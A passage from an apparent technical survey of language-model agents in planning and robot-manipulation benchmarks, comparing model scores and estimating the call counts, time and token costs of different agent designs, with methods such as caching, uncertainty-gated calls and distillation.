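The Arena is the broadest recent evaluation. Its planning part has 157 tasks, mostly household chores, navigation and simple science experiments. Its manipulation part has 182 tasks for simulated robot arms.

| Model | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Fable | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
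| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| OpenAI Sol | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-397B | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-27B | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Household chores have become easy for language models when the home is symbolic and the model reads a list of objects. Seven of the eight tasks that all ten models completed came from VirtualHome. Kumar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly reached the top score in the text version of ALFWorld without help, but had room to improve in BabyAI, where it has to choose one move at a time with a limited view. The best models also read ordinary grid pictures and apply the rules almost without error, and they solve nearly every GridProbe maze when shown the board again every few moves.

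Chores are harder when the agent works from images. On 40 tasks from ALFWorld and the related benchmark ALFRED, Astra completed 29 and Gemini 4 Argon 30, while the three open-weight models completed 4 to 8 each. The open-weight models were much closer to the leaders on questions about spatial relations, so most of the gap appears when they have to act on what they see.

Long chains of physical actions remain hard for every model. The robot benchmark CALVIN sets five goals in a row. Astra reached the first goal in seven or eight of ten attempts and the third in seven. Claude Fable reached the first as often but never reached the third. Across all ten models, 18 attempts reached the fourth goal, and nine of these finished the fifth. Dropping an object can undo earlier progress, and the agent has to notice the drop and pick the object up again.

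Fifteen planning tasks were too hard for all ten models. Eight of them were sitting tasks, like the one with the couch, which require controlling a whole simulated body. Combining models helps little on the planning tasks, since Astra alone completed 126 and all ten models together completed 142.

### Counting calls to the model

Methods of joining a language model to an agent differ greatly in how often they call the model. In DoorKey, if each episode takes the direct route of 18 steps, a million environment steps make about 55,600 episodes. The totals below assume that each call takes one second and that the calls run one after another.

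| Use of the model | Calls | Calls for a million steps | Time in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a plan of subgoals | One per plan | 55,600 | 15 hours |
| Rates skills, as in SayCan | One scoring round per skill (three per episode) | 167,000 | 1.9 days |
| Suggests goals, as in ELLM | One per step unless cached | 1 million | 11.6 days |
| Is the policy and writes its answer | One per step | 1 million | 11.6 days |
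| Is the policy and rates each action, as in GLAM | One per action per step (seven actions) | 7 million | 81 days |
| Has written the program or the reward code | None at run time | 0 | 0 |

A simulator that runs 2,000 steps a second would finish the same million steps in about eight minutes, so the language model accounts for nearly all the running time.

Some entries need qualification. Huang and colleagues' household planner calls the model once for each line of a plan, so its call count is several times higher. A SayCan round scores every skill on the list, so it takes more computing as the list grows. Writing programs and reward code also takes model calls, though for a MiniGrid program the calls cost only about a dollar in total.

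Independent copies of a game can run in parallel. With 32 copies, the number GLAM used in training, 11.6 days shrink to under nine hours if the computer or provider can answer 32 calls at once, but the price stays the same. A single robot can't do this because it has to wait for each answer before it moves.

One second is also optimistic for a strong model that reasons before it answers. In the courier game, Chen and colleagues recorded 184 steps with plain GPT-5. Each step took 41,840 input tokens, 2,017 output tokens and about 50 seconds, if their times are in seconds. At $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the price of a step is

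41,840 × $0.00000125 + 2,017 × $0.00001 = $0.052 + $0.020 = $0.072

At that rate, a million steps would cost about $72,000 and take 575 days in sequence.

More than two-thirds of this price goes to rereading the input at every step, so a shorter, better-chosen history can save money. It can also improve the result. When the agent kept a compact store of learned rules instead of a long record, the input fell to 16,000 tokens, the price fell to $0.054 a step, and hourly profit rose from 21.5 to 55.2. A debate among three copies of the model cost $0.26 a step and earned 31.1 an hour.

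Calls, tokens and time don't always rise together. In one Arena navigation task, Gemini 4 Argon used 17 calls and 158,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's model used 65 calls and 938,000 tokens. Gemini still took slightly longer, 437 seconds against 406, because each of its calls took about four times as long. Failed attempts can also account for most of the cost. Thirteen body-control tasks with generous limits accounted for 82% of the tokens Astra used in failed attempts. Limiting calls and stopping an agent that keeps repeating itself would save most of those tokens.

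### Reducing the number of calls

The simplest way to reduce cost is to have the model write the whole plan in one call. In the kitchen study, ReAct cost about 25 times as much as predicting consequences within a single plan, a ratio close to the number of actions in a task. Planning in one call works when nothing unexpected happens between the steps.

**Caching** stores each answer and reuses it when the same prompt comes up again. The number of calls it saves depends on how much detail the captions include. Suppose a DoorKey caption says only whether the key is in view, out of view or in hand, whether the door is out of view, locked or open, and whether the goal is in view. That allows at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 different captions, so 18 calls could cover a million steps. If captions give exact positions, most captions are new in every layout and the cache saves much less. The builder should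 check the answers to the most common captions by hand, because a wrong goal stored in the cache would misdirect the agent every time its caption came up.

**Asking only when unsure** lets a small policy act alone most of the time. A program can measure its uncertainty by the entropy of its action probabilities:

H = −[ p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₇ ln p₇ ]

If the policy gives "forward" 94% and the other six actions 1% each, H is 0.33. If it gives "forward", "turn left" and "turn right" 30% each and splits the rest evenly, H is 1.45, out of a possible 1.95. With a threshold of 1, the program would call the language model only in the second case. If it calls the model on 5% of steps, a million steps need 50,000 calls, which take 14 hours. Sandfuchs and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which the language model makes rare, general decisions and an ordinary search program finds the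 route. They did not test it.

Calling the language model only when the small policy is unsure certainly reduces the number of calls, but it may not raise the success rate. The small policy can be confident and wrong, especially in a layout unlike those it trained on, and then the language model is never called. The language model also has to do better than the small policy in the situations where the small policy is unsure. In Monteiro and colleagues' figures, the small policy fails in 11% of episodes and the language model succeeds in 62%. If the language model took over only in the episodes that the small policy fails, and still succeeded in 62% of them, success would rise from 89% to about 96%. Success could fall below 89% if the gate handed over episodes that the small policy would have won.

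**Distillation** trains the small policy to imitate the model's advice and then drops the model. A typical training objective is

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × (−ln p)

where p is the probability that the small policy gives to the advised action. If p is 0.1 the second part is 2.3, and if p is 0.9 it is 0.1, so training pulls the policy towards the advice. The builder lowers λ to zero over time, so that the environment's own reward can correct advice that was wrong. If the model labels 20,000 situations at one second each, it works for five and a half hours, and afterwards the policy needs no calls at all.

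Chirra and colleagues trained their Hanabi network in this way, with a fixed λ and a program's choices as the advice. With an unfamiliar partner, it scored about 22 of 25 points, while networks trained without the advice scored 4 to 6.

Imitation alone performed worse in the tests of GLAM and RoboAgent, so a distilled policy needs to train in the environment before the builder removes the language model. During this training, the model's advice should be available in the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.
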